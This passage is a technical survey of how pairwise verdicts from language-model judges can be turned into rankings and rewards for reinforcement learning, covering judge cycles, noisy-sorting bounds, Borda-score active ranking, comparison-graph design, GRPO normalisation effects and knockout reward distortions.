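A developer can only detect a cycle among three answers by comparing all three pairs. If each verdict is independently right with probability q, three answers form a cycle with probability q(1 − q), which is 21 percent at q = 0.7 and 25 percent for a judge that guesses at random. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. A low cycle rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

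Cycle rates also depend heavily on the definition. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 67.96 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, measured as the share of answers that are in any cycle among seven answers to a question. It counts a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and a tie can complete a cycle.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at where the inconsistencies come from. GPT-4-Turbo compared answers to AlpacaEval instructions from three models at a time, judging each pair twice in each order. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0 percent of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5 percent when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent in every case. These counts include near-ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie. Excluding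 these near-ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rates were between 0.25 and 2.9 percent.

Position bias played a large part in the inconsistencies. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 68 instructions, and on 67 of those at least one verdict changed with the order of the answers. Judging each pair in both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer inconsistencies than picking an order at random. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders produced slightly more, because its two verdicts often contradicted each other and averaged out to a tie. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of inconsistent instructions from 68 to 153.

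### How cycles make rankings depend on the baseline

Cycles are a particular problem for schemes that compare every answer with one anchor, because the ranking then depends on which answer is the anchor. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With A as the anchor, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B even though B beats C. With B as the anchor, A ranks above C, and with C as the anchor, B ranks above A.

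Xu and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they ranked 20 language models by win rate against a baseline, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. The win rates averaged over all instructions contained no cycles, but they did contain smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 percent of the time. Sampling noise may explain some of the changes in rank between closely matched models.

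The proposed remedy is a round-robin followed by Bradley-Terry fitting, which finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. This reduces the effect of cycles because each model's position depends on all its opponents. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlates with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers from anonymous models. In the length-controlled columns, a statistical model has adjusted the verdicts for answer length.

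| Ranking method | Spearman | Spearman, length-controlled | Kendall | Kendall, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 81.4% | 95.0% | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin with Bradley-Terry | 85.4% | 96.4% | 68.4% | 86.3% |

The round-robin raised the Spearman correlation by 4.0 points but needed 190 pairings of models instead of 19. Correcting for length raised it by 13.6 points with no extra comparisons, by reducing a persistent bias that more calls to the same judge would not have removed. The Bradley-Terry fit adds little to the ordering here, because in a complete round-robin it ranks the models exactly as their win rates do. It is more useful when some pairs are missing.

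Xu and colleagues' Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) skips most pairs of models. Models join the ranking one at a time, and each new model is first compared with a randomly chosen ranked model on every instruction. Before each further pairing, SWIM refits the Bradley-Terry strengths and picks the ranked model closest in strength to the new one, excluding those already paired with it. With s models already ranked, the new model is paired with log₂ s of them, rounded up, and always at least one. Ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a full round-robin. In repeated tests on random subsets of the models, SWIM matched Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did, and both beat the fixed baseline. These tests did not control for length.

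For a group of eight answers, SWIM's schedule would take 15 comparisons instead of 28, but its success at ranking models may not carry over to ranking answers. Each pairing of models averages verdicts over hundreds of instructions, while two answers in a training group share a single prompt, so one wrong verdict could send a new answer to the wrong part of the ranking. The fit can also fail with so few verdicts, because an answer that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting strength. SWIM's comparisons also have to run one after another.

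### Repairing cycles before computing rewards

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5 to 9 percent of four-answer groups. Their method compares every pair and then discards the verdicts that contradict an overall order. To build that order, it puts unbeaten answers at the top and winless ones at the bottom, then repeatedly picks the answer with the highest number of wins minus losses among those remaining. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts. The repair doesn't change the number of judge calls.

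With Qwen3-14B as the policy, the repair scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, 1.3 points more than plain win rates, and 8.56 on WritingBench, 0.12 more. It scored 8.06 on the first turn of MT-Bench, slightly better than both plain win rates and pointwise scores, though plain win rates had done worse than pointwise scores there. With Qwen3-8B, the Arena-Hard score rose by 0.6 points and the WritingBench score barely changed. The 1.3-point gain is only about twice its standard error over five runs. HodgeRank, a least-squares fit that keeps every verdict, reached 52.5 on Arena-Hard with the 14B policy, so removing cycles may matter less than using all the results together.

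A small group often contains too little evidence to show which verdict is wrong. In the earlier example, A beats everyone and B, C and D form a cycle, so each of those three has one win and one loss against the other two. The repair still discards one of the cycle's three verdicts, and which one depends on how the software breaks ties.

The method also assumes that cycles come from random noise. With the main judging prompt, Qwen3-32B was right in 85.7 percent of test comparisons and produced cycles in 6.7 percent of groups. If its errors were independent and there were no ties, about 12 percent of trios would form cycles, and the share of groups with a cycle would be even higher because each group of four contains four trios. Many of its errors are therefore probably consistent with one another, and cycle repair cannot find errors that form a consistent order.

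Yu and colleagues removed contradictory verdicts from a judge's training data. The share of answers in cycles fell from 64.28 to 50.50 percent, but the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

Some cycles may not be errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that they can arise when a model switches between several consistent orders. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Taking a majority vote over more calls makes this cycle more likely to appear.

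## How few comparisons can recover a ranking?

Putting eight answers in order means picking one of 8! = 40,320 possible orders, which takes log₂ 40,320 = 15.3 bits of information. A verdict from a perfect judge supplies at most one bit, so even that judge needs at least 16 comparisons. A verdict that is wrong with probability p supplies at most

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A verdict provides at most 0.53 bits of information if the judge errs 10 percent of the time, and 0.12 bits if it errs 30 percent of the time. Ranking eight answers takes 15.3 bits, so near-certain recovery needs at least about 29 comparisons with the first judge and 129 with the second, assuming that every verdict errs independently and at the same rate. A round-robin in one presentation order has only 28 comparisons, just under the minimum for the first judge and far below it for the second.

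A round-robin can recover the exact order only if the judge is right about all seven pairs of neighbours in the true order. If the judge gets one of these pairs wrong, swapping the two answers changes no other pair, so the swapped order agrees with one more verdict than the true order does. Any method that picks the order agreeing with the most verdicts will therefore not pick the true one. The chance that the judge gets all seven pairs right is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, for the better judge and 0.7⁷, or 8 percent, for the worse one.

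### Sorting when repeated calls err independently

If the judge's errors are fresh on every call, repetition can fix the neighbours. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many comparisons this takes. To sort n items with a chance of error that vanishes as n grows, an algorithm needs, to leading order,

[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] × n log₂ n

comparisons, and they give an algorithm that achieves it. The number in square brackets is 2.28 at p = 0.1. The best earlier results had only placed it between 1.88 and 6.21. At p = 0.3 it is 10.5.

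The term 1/I(p) is the information count from above, since an order of n items takes roughly n log₂ n bits to specify. The other term counts the comparisons needed to check neighbours. Even given a finished list, the algorithm would have to confirm each adjacent pair with an error rate of about 1/n, and only comparisons of nearby items help with that. Gu and Xu's algorithm therefore sorts a small random sample, uses a noisy binary search to find roughly where each remaining item belongs among the sampled ones, and makes careful repeated checks only for items that land in the same stretch. Sorting by binary insertion alone doubles the number of comparisons needed for checking.

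The best way to settle a single pair is to keep asking the judge until one answer leads by a fixed number of verdicts. To set that lead, the developer has to know the judge's error rate. The table applies Gu and Xu's formula to a target of 95 percent certainty.

| How often the judge is right on this pair | Lead required | Average calls, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 4 | 10 |
| 60% | 8 | 40 |
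| 55% | 15 | 150 |
| 51% | 74 | 3,700 |

Halving the margin by which the judge beats chance multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about four. This inverse-square relationship appears in nearly every result on ranking, and it is why recovering an exact order takes so many comparisons when a policy's answers are similar.

For n = 8, the sorting formula gives 55 comparisons for a judge that errs 10 percent of the time and 251 for one that errs 30 percent of the time. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for large n. A bigger problem is that it assumes independent errors. When a judge mostly repeats its errors, as the Qwen3 judges in the previous section did, repeating a comparison adds almost no information.

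### Sorting when errors persist

In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied ranking when each pair has a single verdict that never changes. Each verdict is right with some fixed probability above one half, and errors on different pairs are independent. No algorithm can reliably find the true order, because nothing can correct a wrong verdict between items that are adjacent in that order. They therefore aimed for an order that puts every item close to its true position.

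One method looks for the order of the n answers that contradicts the fewest verdicts, which is also the most likely order if all pairs have the same error rate. With high probability, the average answer is off by a number of places that doesn't grow with n, and no answer is off by more than a multiple of log n. The method can achieve this with a number of comparisons proportional to n log n. It is impractical for long lists, but with eight answers a computer can try all 40,320 orders.

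*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) removed the computational obstacle with an algorithm called RiffleSort. It sorts a small sample, then inserts the other items in batches, doubling the list each time. Each batch pushes some items out of place, so the algorithm repairs the list locally before adding the next. The running time is proportional to n log n, and the displacements match Braverman and Mossel's. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee displacements smaller by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires an error rate below 1/4 if comparisons are equally likely to be wrong for every pair, or below 1/11 if some pairs may be much easier to compare than others.

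Ranking answers by wins in a round-robin can keep them close to their true positions even when the judge makes many mistakes. Suppose a judge compares every pair in a group of eight answers and has an independent 30 percent chance of getting each pair wrong. Two neighbours in the true ranking come out in the right order 48.8 percent of the time, tied 20.5 percent and reversed 30.7 percent. The best and worst answers come out in the right order 89.0 percent of the time and reversed only 4.2 percent. Real judges usually make fewer mistakes on pairs with a large gap in quality, so their errors are even more concentrated among answers of similar quality.

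These results all depend on errors being independent across pairs. A judge biased toward long answers can place one padded answer above every better one, and the guarantees on displacement don't cover that case.

The theoretical saving in comparisons is also small for small groups. If we ignore the unknown constant, n log₂ n is 24 for eight answers, while a round-robin takes 28 comparisons. For 64 answers, the figures are 384 and 2,016.

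### Active ranking and the Borda score

Sorting algorithms assume that a true order exists and that the better answer wins each comparison more often than not. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, drop both assumptions. They rank items by the Borda score, the chance that an item beats an opponent drawn at random from the others:

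τᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ P(i beats j), summed over all j other than i.

An answer's round-robin win rate estimates its Borda score. Borda scores exist for every set of win probabilities, even one with cycles. Three answers in an evenly balanced cycle have the same score. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, ranking by Borda score gives the same order as ranking by strength.

Their algorithm compares every unplaced item with one random opponent per round, then updates the item's estimated share of wins and the confidence interval around it. Once an item's estimate is far enough from those on the other side of a boundary, such as the line between the top four and the rest, the algorithm places the item and uses later rounds for those still in doubt.

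To find the top k of n items, numbered from best to worst, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons on the order of

Σ 1/(τᵢ − τₖ₊₁)² over the top k, plus Σ 1/(τₖ − τᵢ)² over the rest,

and Heckel and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, up to logarithmic factors. An obviously good or obviously bad item is cheap, while an item near the boundary is expensive. Counting wins over random pairs that are fixed in advance takes about n log n/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)² comparisons, because it spends as much on the easy items as on the hardest ones. With scores spaced 1/n apart, the totals grow as n² for the active method and n³ for the fixed one.

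These savings begin only after many comparisons, because active ranking pairs answers at random until it places one. With the constants in the paper's proof, eight answers and a 10 percent tolerance for failure, the algorithm cannot place any answer before round 174, or 1,392 comparisons, even if one answer has won every match and another has lost every one. The paper acknowledges that these constants are conservative. With the smaller constants from its simulations, the earliest possible placement is in round 7, after 56 comparisons, which is still as many as two full round-robins.

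*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tried the algorithm in practice and found it overly conservative, with many pairs left unresolved. On two datasets, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons, active ranking estimated Borda scores with almost the same accuracy as plain counting over random pairs. Plain counting could also make all its comparisons in parallel, while active ranking had to wait for earlier results.

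Choosing opponents at random wastes comparisons when the judge is nearly perfect. With a perfect judge, seven comparisons are enough to find the best of eight answers by keeping the winner each time. A method that estimates Borda scores from random opponents still has to distinguish the best answer, which beats all seven others, from the second-best, which beats six. Its estimates are noisy because the opponents are drawn at random, even though the judge makes no errors. For n answers, the number of comparisons it needs in this case grows as n² log n.

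### What a Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. The model has so few parameters that one would expect a larger saving.

Part of the reason is that their algorithm never estimates a separate win probability for every pair. For eight answers it estimates only eight averages, so it already avoids most of the comparisons that assuming a Bradley-Terry model would save. The other part is that telling close answers apart, which takes the most comparisons, is as hard when the model holds as when it doesn't. For any achievable set of Borda scores, there is a Bradley-Terry model with exactly those scores, and a slight change to its strengths reverses two close answers while leaving every win probability almost the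 same. An algorithm has to collect enough verdicts to tell the two versions apart, and knowing the formula behind the probabilities does not make the verdicts more informative.

"At most logarithmic" describes growth, so the theorem does not rule out savings by a constant factor. For a group of eight, needing a third as many comparisons would matter a great deal. But relying on a model that is slightly wrong is risky. In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random ones. Two algorithms designed for the Bradley-Terry model then failed often, while theirs still returned accurate rankings. The specialised algorithms did better only when win probabilities were very close to 0 or 1.

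Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, show how the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking depends on how reliably the judge separates neighbouring items. For each item i, let Δᵢ be P − ½, where P is the probability that the judge correctly orders that item and its closest neighbour. The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/Δᵢ², times a factor that grows with log(n/δ), where n is the number of items and δ is the tolerated chance of error. Their matching upper bound assumes that the judge is at least as accurate on distant pairs as on the closer pairs between them.

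Suppose the better answer wins 80 percent of comparisons between neighbours, except for one close pair where it wins 55 percent. The two close answers contribute 400 each to the sum and the other six about 11 each, for a total of 867. So 92 percent of the comparisons go toward deciding which of two nearly equal answers is better.

Ranking items that are close in quality still takes many judge calls, even if each call ranks every item at once. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that the number of these full rankings needed grows, in the worst case, as V/ε², where ε is the smallest gap in quality and V is the variance of the noise.

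### Settling for an approximate order

A developer can avoid most of the comparisons by not separating answers that are nearly equal. One way is to let the ranking reverse two answers whenever the better one wins less than a share ½ + ε of their comparisons. With ε = 0.1, the ranking may reverse any pair on which the judge is less than 60 percent accurate. According to a summary by Ren and colleagues, existing algorithms then need on the order of n log(n/δ)/ε² comparisons, however small the true gaps are. These algorithms require some regularity in the win probabilities, which rules out cycles.

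Another way to reduce comparisons is to sort items into coarse groups and accept a few in the wrong group. In *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018) look for the top k items while allowing up to h wrong ones. Their algorithm, Hamming-LUCB, is designed to separate the best k − h items from the worst n − k − h. It then fills the remaining h places with items from the middle, which may not be the right ones. When scores are evenly spaced, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about h. In a simulation based on a survey of 263 proposals for New York City, the number of comparisons needed to find the top 35 fell by about the same factor.

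The table applies their formulas to finding the top four of eight answers with evenly spaced Borda scores. The entries are relative numbers of comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Random pairs fixed in advance | Adaptive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact top four | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Top four with at most one wrong member | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Lowering the goal saves more comparisons than adaptive pairing does. Accepting one wrong member cuts the fixed design's comparisons to a ninth, whereas adaptive pairing cuts those for the exact task to about a third. Once the developer accepts the error, adaptive pairing saves only about another quarter, and the omitted constants could easily cancel that saving. For an exact order of all eight answers, the adaptive formula gives 8.0, since every answer then has a neighbour one step away.

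Hamming-LUCB can still waste comparisons when many answers are almost tied around the boundary, because it tries to separate some of them more precisely than necessary. Heckel and colleagues show that in such cases a rough measurement followed by random guessing can use far fewer comparisons. Groups late in training may well have many near-ties of this kind.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an algorithm for exact top-k selection under Bradley-Terry and similar models. Its average number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum as the tolerated chance of error approaches zero. But reward computation usually involves only a couple of dozen comparisons and a high tolerance for error.

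### The shape of a fixed design

If the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, the judge calls can run at the same time. The choice of pairs can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each answer and a line for each compared pair. The graph must be connected to produce a full ranking, so randomly matching the answers into four separate pairs cannot produce one.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed how the shape of the comparison graph affects estimates of the items' strengths under Bradley-Terry and related models. For n items and B comparisons spread evenly over the graph, the total squared error grows as n²/B if the graph is complete, a star (every item is compared with one central item) or an expander (a sparse graph without bottlenecks). For a chain, a ring or two clusters joined by a single line, the worst-case error grows at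 least as fast as n³/B. Errors accumulate along a chain because its two ends can be compared only through all the items between them.

Growth rates do not settle the matter for eight answers, but a more exact formula does. Write m for the number of distinct pairs in the graph and λ for the nonzero eigenvalues of its Laplacian, the matrix with each answer's number of opponents on the diagonal and −1 for each compared pair. The error is then proportional to

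(m/B) × Σ 1/λ.

Shah and colleagues proved this for comparisons that return a noisy numerical difference and conjectured it for win-or-lose verdicts. For a round-robin of eight, all seven eigenvalues are 8, so the error is (28 × 7/8)/B = 24.5/B. The table compares other designs with the round-robin. Its last column gives the highest effective resistance between any two answers if the judge sees each pair once. Effective resistance is the electrical resistance there would be between two answers if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor.

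| Design for eight answers | Distinct pairs | Error with the same total budget (all pairs = 1) | Highest resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Two halves, with every pair across them | 16 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Cube: three opponents each | 12 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Ring: two opponents each | 8 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Star: one anchor | 7 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Two round-robins of four, joined by one pair | 13 | 2.26 | 2.00 |
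| Chain | 7 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

The cube design places eight answers at the corners of a cube and compares those joined by an edge, so each answer has three opponents. One pass uses 43 percent as many comparisons as a round-robin and has about 2.8 times the squared error, which makes it almost as efficient per comparison. The design with two joined round-robins uses one more comparison than the cube but is much worse, because only one comparison connects its two halves. Shah and colleagues also recommend sparse expanders for small budgets.

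The comparison at equal budgets makes the star and the chain look better than they are. Each has only seven pairs, so a larger budget means asking the judge about the same pairs again, which helps only if the judge's errors on repeated calls are independent. If the judge always repeats its verdict, a star only separates the answers that beat the anchor from those that lose to it, and further calls can't rank the answers within either group. A design with more opponents per answer gets new information from each call.

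Effective resistance comes from a result published in October 2026. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the estimated difference between any two items i and j for any fixed design. With natural logarithms, and up to a constant that depends on the range of strengths, the error is at most

√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where Rᵢⱼ is the resistance between the two items and λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is low if the graph has a bottleneck. In a well-connected graph, the resistance is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of opponents that item i meets. So once there are no bottlenecks, the precision of an answer's estimate depends mainly on how many opponents it has, and it matters little which ones they are. The theorem describes large n, and for eight answers it is a guide to design and not a guarantee.

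Han and colleagues also show that when pairs are chosen at random, all the estimates converge as the number of answers, n, grows, provided every pair's chance of selection exceeds log n/n by a further logarithmic factor. A random graph becomes connected at roughly log n/n. For eight answers, that is 26 percent, or about seven comparisons per group, which would leave an average of 0.97 answers per group with no comparison at all. In small groups, a developer should therefore give each answer the same number of opponents and randomise only which answer takes which place in the design.

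Even a well-shaped design may not yield finite Bradley-Terry strengths. Han and colleagues note that a finite best fit exists only if, however the answers are split into two sets, each set has at least one win over the other. One pass over a star or a chain can never meet this condition. No design can meet it if the judge's verdicts are perfectly consistent, because the top answer then never loses.

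## What does a policy update need from a ranking?

A policy update can use a ranking with some answers out of order, as long as better answers get higher advantages on average. Each training step combines advantages from many groups, so a wrong verdict in one group does little harm if verdicts in other groups err in the opposite direction about as often. The noise still has to be small enough for training to make progress within the budget.

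### One random opponent

Let sᵢ be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of answer i fastest, and let Aᵢ be that answer's advantage. Apart from the limits on abrupt changes, an update moves the policy's parameters along the sum of Aᵢsᵢ, so it is linear in the advantages. Suppose the training software compares answer i with one opponent drawn at random from the other N − 1 answers, and gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This reward is an unbiased estimate of the answer's Borda score, which is its expected win rate in a full round-robin. Subtracting the group's mean reward shifts the expected value by one half for every answer, because the win rates in a group always average one half. But the estimate is noisy. For an answer that wins half its comparisons, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.19 for the average of seven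 independent verdicts.

Because the update is linear, these errors average out across prompts. Yu proves this for answers sampled independently from the policy. With any number of random opponents, the expected update is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy.

One comparison provides a result for both answers, so four random pairs give every answer in a group of eight an opponent. *PAIR* (2026) rewrites the ordinary group update as a sum over pairs:

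N × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)sᵢ = Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs.

Every pair has the same expectation, so judging a random selection of pairs adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. The selection must not depend on the answers' quality. An adaptive scheme breaks this condition because it uses earlier results to pick opponents.

### Errors that average out

Yu shows that if a judge reverses each verdict with probability ε, the expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so an error rate of 25 percent halves it. Errors concentrated on close pairs weaken the update less, because clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. If the order of the answers is random, position bias adds only noise. In Yu's experiments, training collapsed when 25 percent of verdicts were flipped independently, but the same rate of errors from near-ties or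 position bias barely affected it.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared how much the same faulty checker harms training and answer selection. The policy was a one-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics from right-or-wrong rewards. With correct rewards, its accuracy rose from 18.3 to 44.4 percent. With 10 percent of the rewards flipped, two runs achieved 91 and 106 percent of that gain. Using the same checker to pick the best of 32 answers achieved only 57 percent of the possible improvement. With 30 percent flipped, selection achieved 14 percent, while two training runs achieved 61 and 83 percent on a separate set of questions. Training averages over thousands of rewards, but selection depends on a single answer, and on a hard question most of the answers marked correct may be mistakes.

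This tolerance varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were reversed on 40 percent of questions, versus 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30 percent. In another study, flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

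*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that most of the theory also assumes independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Errors that are correlated within a group can still cancel across prompts, but a preference for long answers pushes the reward the same way on every prompt. This changes the expected win rate, so the policy learns the preference more reliably with more data.

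### Where the standard deviation breaks the argument

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and both depend on the same noisy verdicts. The average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, so the divided advantages can be wrong on average even when the win rates are right on average.

Suppose A always beats B, C and D, and those three are equally good, so the judge picks between them at random. Their true win rates are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which would give A an advantage of 1.73. In a single round-robin, the three comparisons among B, C and D produce a cycle a quarter of the time and a strict order otherwise. A's advantage is 1.73 after a cycle and 1.34 after a strict order, for an average of 1.44. Averaging over more groups does not raise this to 1.73.

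The distortion is larger when each answer meets one independently drawn opponent, because the number of winners then varies. A lone winner among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven winners gets 0.38. Designs whose set of rewards never changes avoid this problem. Four separate pairs always produce four wins and four losses, so the standard deviation is always 0.5 and dividing by it only changes the scale.

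The division does not cancel the shrinkage from random flips, although Hou argues that it does so exactly. It would if the flips only scaled the rewards, but they also add noise, which raises the standard deviation. If 20 percent of answers are correct and 10 percent of rewards flip, the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks by 20 percent while the standard deviation rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The signal after division is about 73 percent of its original size. Hou's other explanation, that the Adam optimiser largely compensates for a uniform change in the size of updates, is more plausible.

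The division also changes how much each prompt counts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, which gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, as Yu does, avoids most of these problems.

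### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

With a fixed number of judge calls, a developer can judge many prompts lightly or rank a few well. The noise in the update has a simple form if the directions sᵢ of different answers are unrelated and equally long. For a judge with accuracy q and a design that gives every answer d random opponents, the variance from one prompt is proportional to

(1 + (d − 1)(2q − 1)²/3) / d.

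The term with 1/3 appears because two results for the same answer are correlated, since a good answer tends to win both. The table applies the formula to groups of eight, with the variance of a full round-robin set to 1. The cube design from the previous section gives each answer three opponents.

| Judge's accuracy | Four pairs, same prompts | Four pairs, same calls | Cube, same prompts | Cube, same calls |
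|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.33 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 3.07 | 0.44 | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 5.30 | 0.76 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 7.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

With a perfect judge, comparing four pairs of the eight answers takes a seventh of the calls of a full round-robin and has only 2.33 times the variance. Much of the noise comes from which answers the policy sampled, and more comparisons among the same eight answers cannot remove it. Using the saved calls on new prompts reduces the variance to a third of the round-robin's.

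However, new prompts need new answers. For the same number of judge calls, judging four pairs per prompt requires seven times as many answers as a round-robin. When both generation and judging are counted, four pairs beat the round-robin with a perfect judge if generating an answer takes less compute than 1.75 judge calls. With a judge that is right 70 percent of the time, that limit drops to about 0.2 calls. Short chat answers may fall under the 1.75-call limit, but long agent transcripts often will not.

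These thresholds leave out differences between prompts, which favour spreading the calls more widely. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that with B answers in total and m per prompt, the variance of the update is

(within-prompt variance + m × between-prompt variance) / B.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, eight answers per prompt consistently gave noisier updates than one answer for each of eight times as many prompts, especially when the prompts came from several fields. This result supports small groups but not groups of one, because a comparison needs at least two answers and the single answers needed a reward baseline computed from other samples.

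Lower variance does not always produce a better policy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), raising the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 with a fixed total batch barely affected the results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found similar peak performance with 5 and 64 answers per prompt, but 5 took less computation. The number of answers per prompt may therefore affect the computation needed more than the final result.

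In tasks with many steps, Yu found that 10 percent of the comparisons were enough when they covered all pairs at a few points in time, but not when they covered one random pair at every step. Neighbouring steps of the same attempt probably repeat much of the same information, whereas a new prompt adds new information.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that labelling many examples once beats labelling a few repeatedly when examples are cheap, human labels are expensive and the annotators are good enough. A developer can also choose more informative pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generate a large pool of answers and select pairs by their expected effect on the final policy instead of on ranking accuracy. Their selection methods needed fewer labels than common alternatives for the same result, but apply to direct preference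 optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

### What a knockout rewards

A scheme can also change the reward systematically, and no number of prompts will average that change out. Consider a knockout with eight answers, where the reward is the number of matches won. If an answer beats every opponent with probability p, it wins the first match with probability p, the first two with probability p² and all three with probability p³. Its expected number of wins is therefore

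p + p² + p³,

while its expected win rate in a round-robin is p.

| Chance of winning each match | Expected win rate | Expected knockout wins | Extra wins per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.028 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 1.53 | 0.039 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.44 | 0.052 |

An improvement near the top adds about four times as much reward as the same improvement near the bottom, because winning one match gives a strong answer the chance to win more. The reward also favours risky styles of answer. A style that always has a 50 percent chance of winning a match earns 0.88 wins on average, while one that has a 90 percent chance half the time and a 10 percent chance otherwise earns 1.28, even though its average chance is the same.

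In a real knockout, later opponents are stronger because they have already won. With a perfect judge and a random draw, the expected wins from best to worst are 3, 1.43, 1, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14 and 0. The gap between the best two answers is 11 times the gap between the worst two, whereas in a round-robin all the gaps are equal.

Each knockout also leaves four answers tied with no wins. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantage is −0.83, compared with +0.12 for one win, +1.07 for two and +2.02 for three. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer meets the best in the first round one time in seven and then gets the same penalty as the worst. Averages over many draws still separate the weaker answers, but the differences between them are small and the noise is large.

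The extra weight that knockouts put on the top of the ranking may help or hurt training, depending on how often the policy already produces excellent answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a mediocre answer can slow training if the policy already produces it much more often than the best one. Giving the mediocre answer a low reward then speeds up learning. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier, partial credit sometimes led the policy to learn only that one, while rewarding only answers that met both constraints taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

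Round-robin win rates also change the reward, because they don't measure how much better one answer is than another. In Yu's example, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90 percent of comparisons, so training on win rates prefers it. GRPO also chose the second action in all 20 test runs, even with the numerical rewards. Training chose the action with the better average only when the advantage wasn't divided by the standard deviation.

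### Rewards that depend on the other answers

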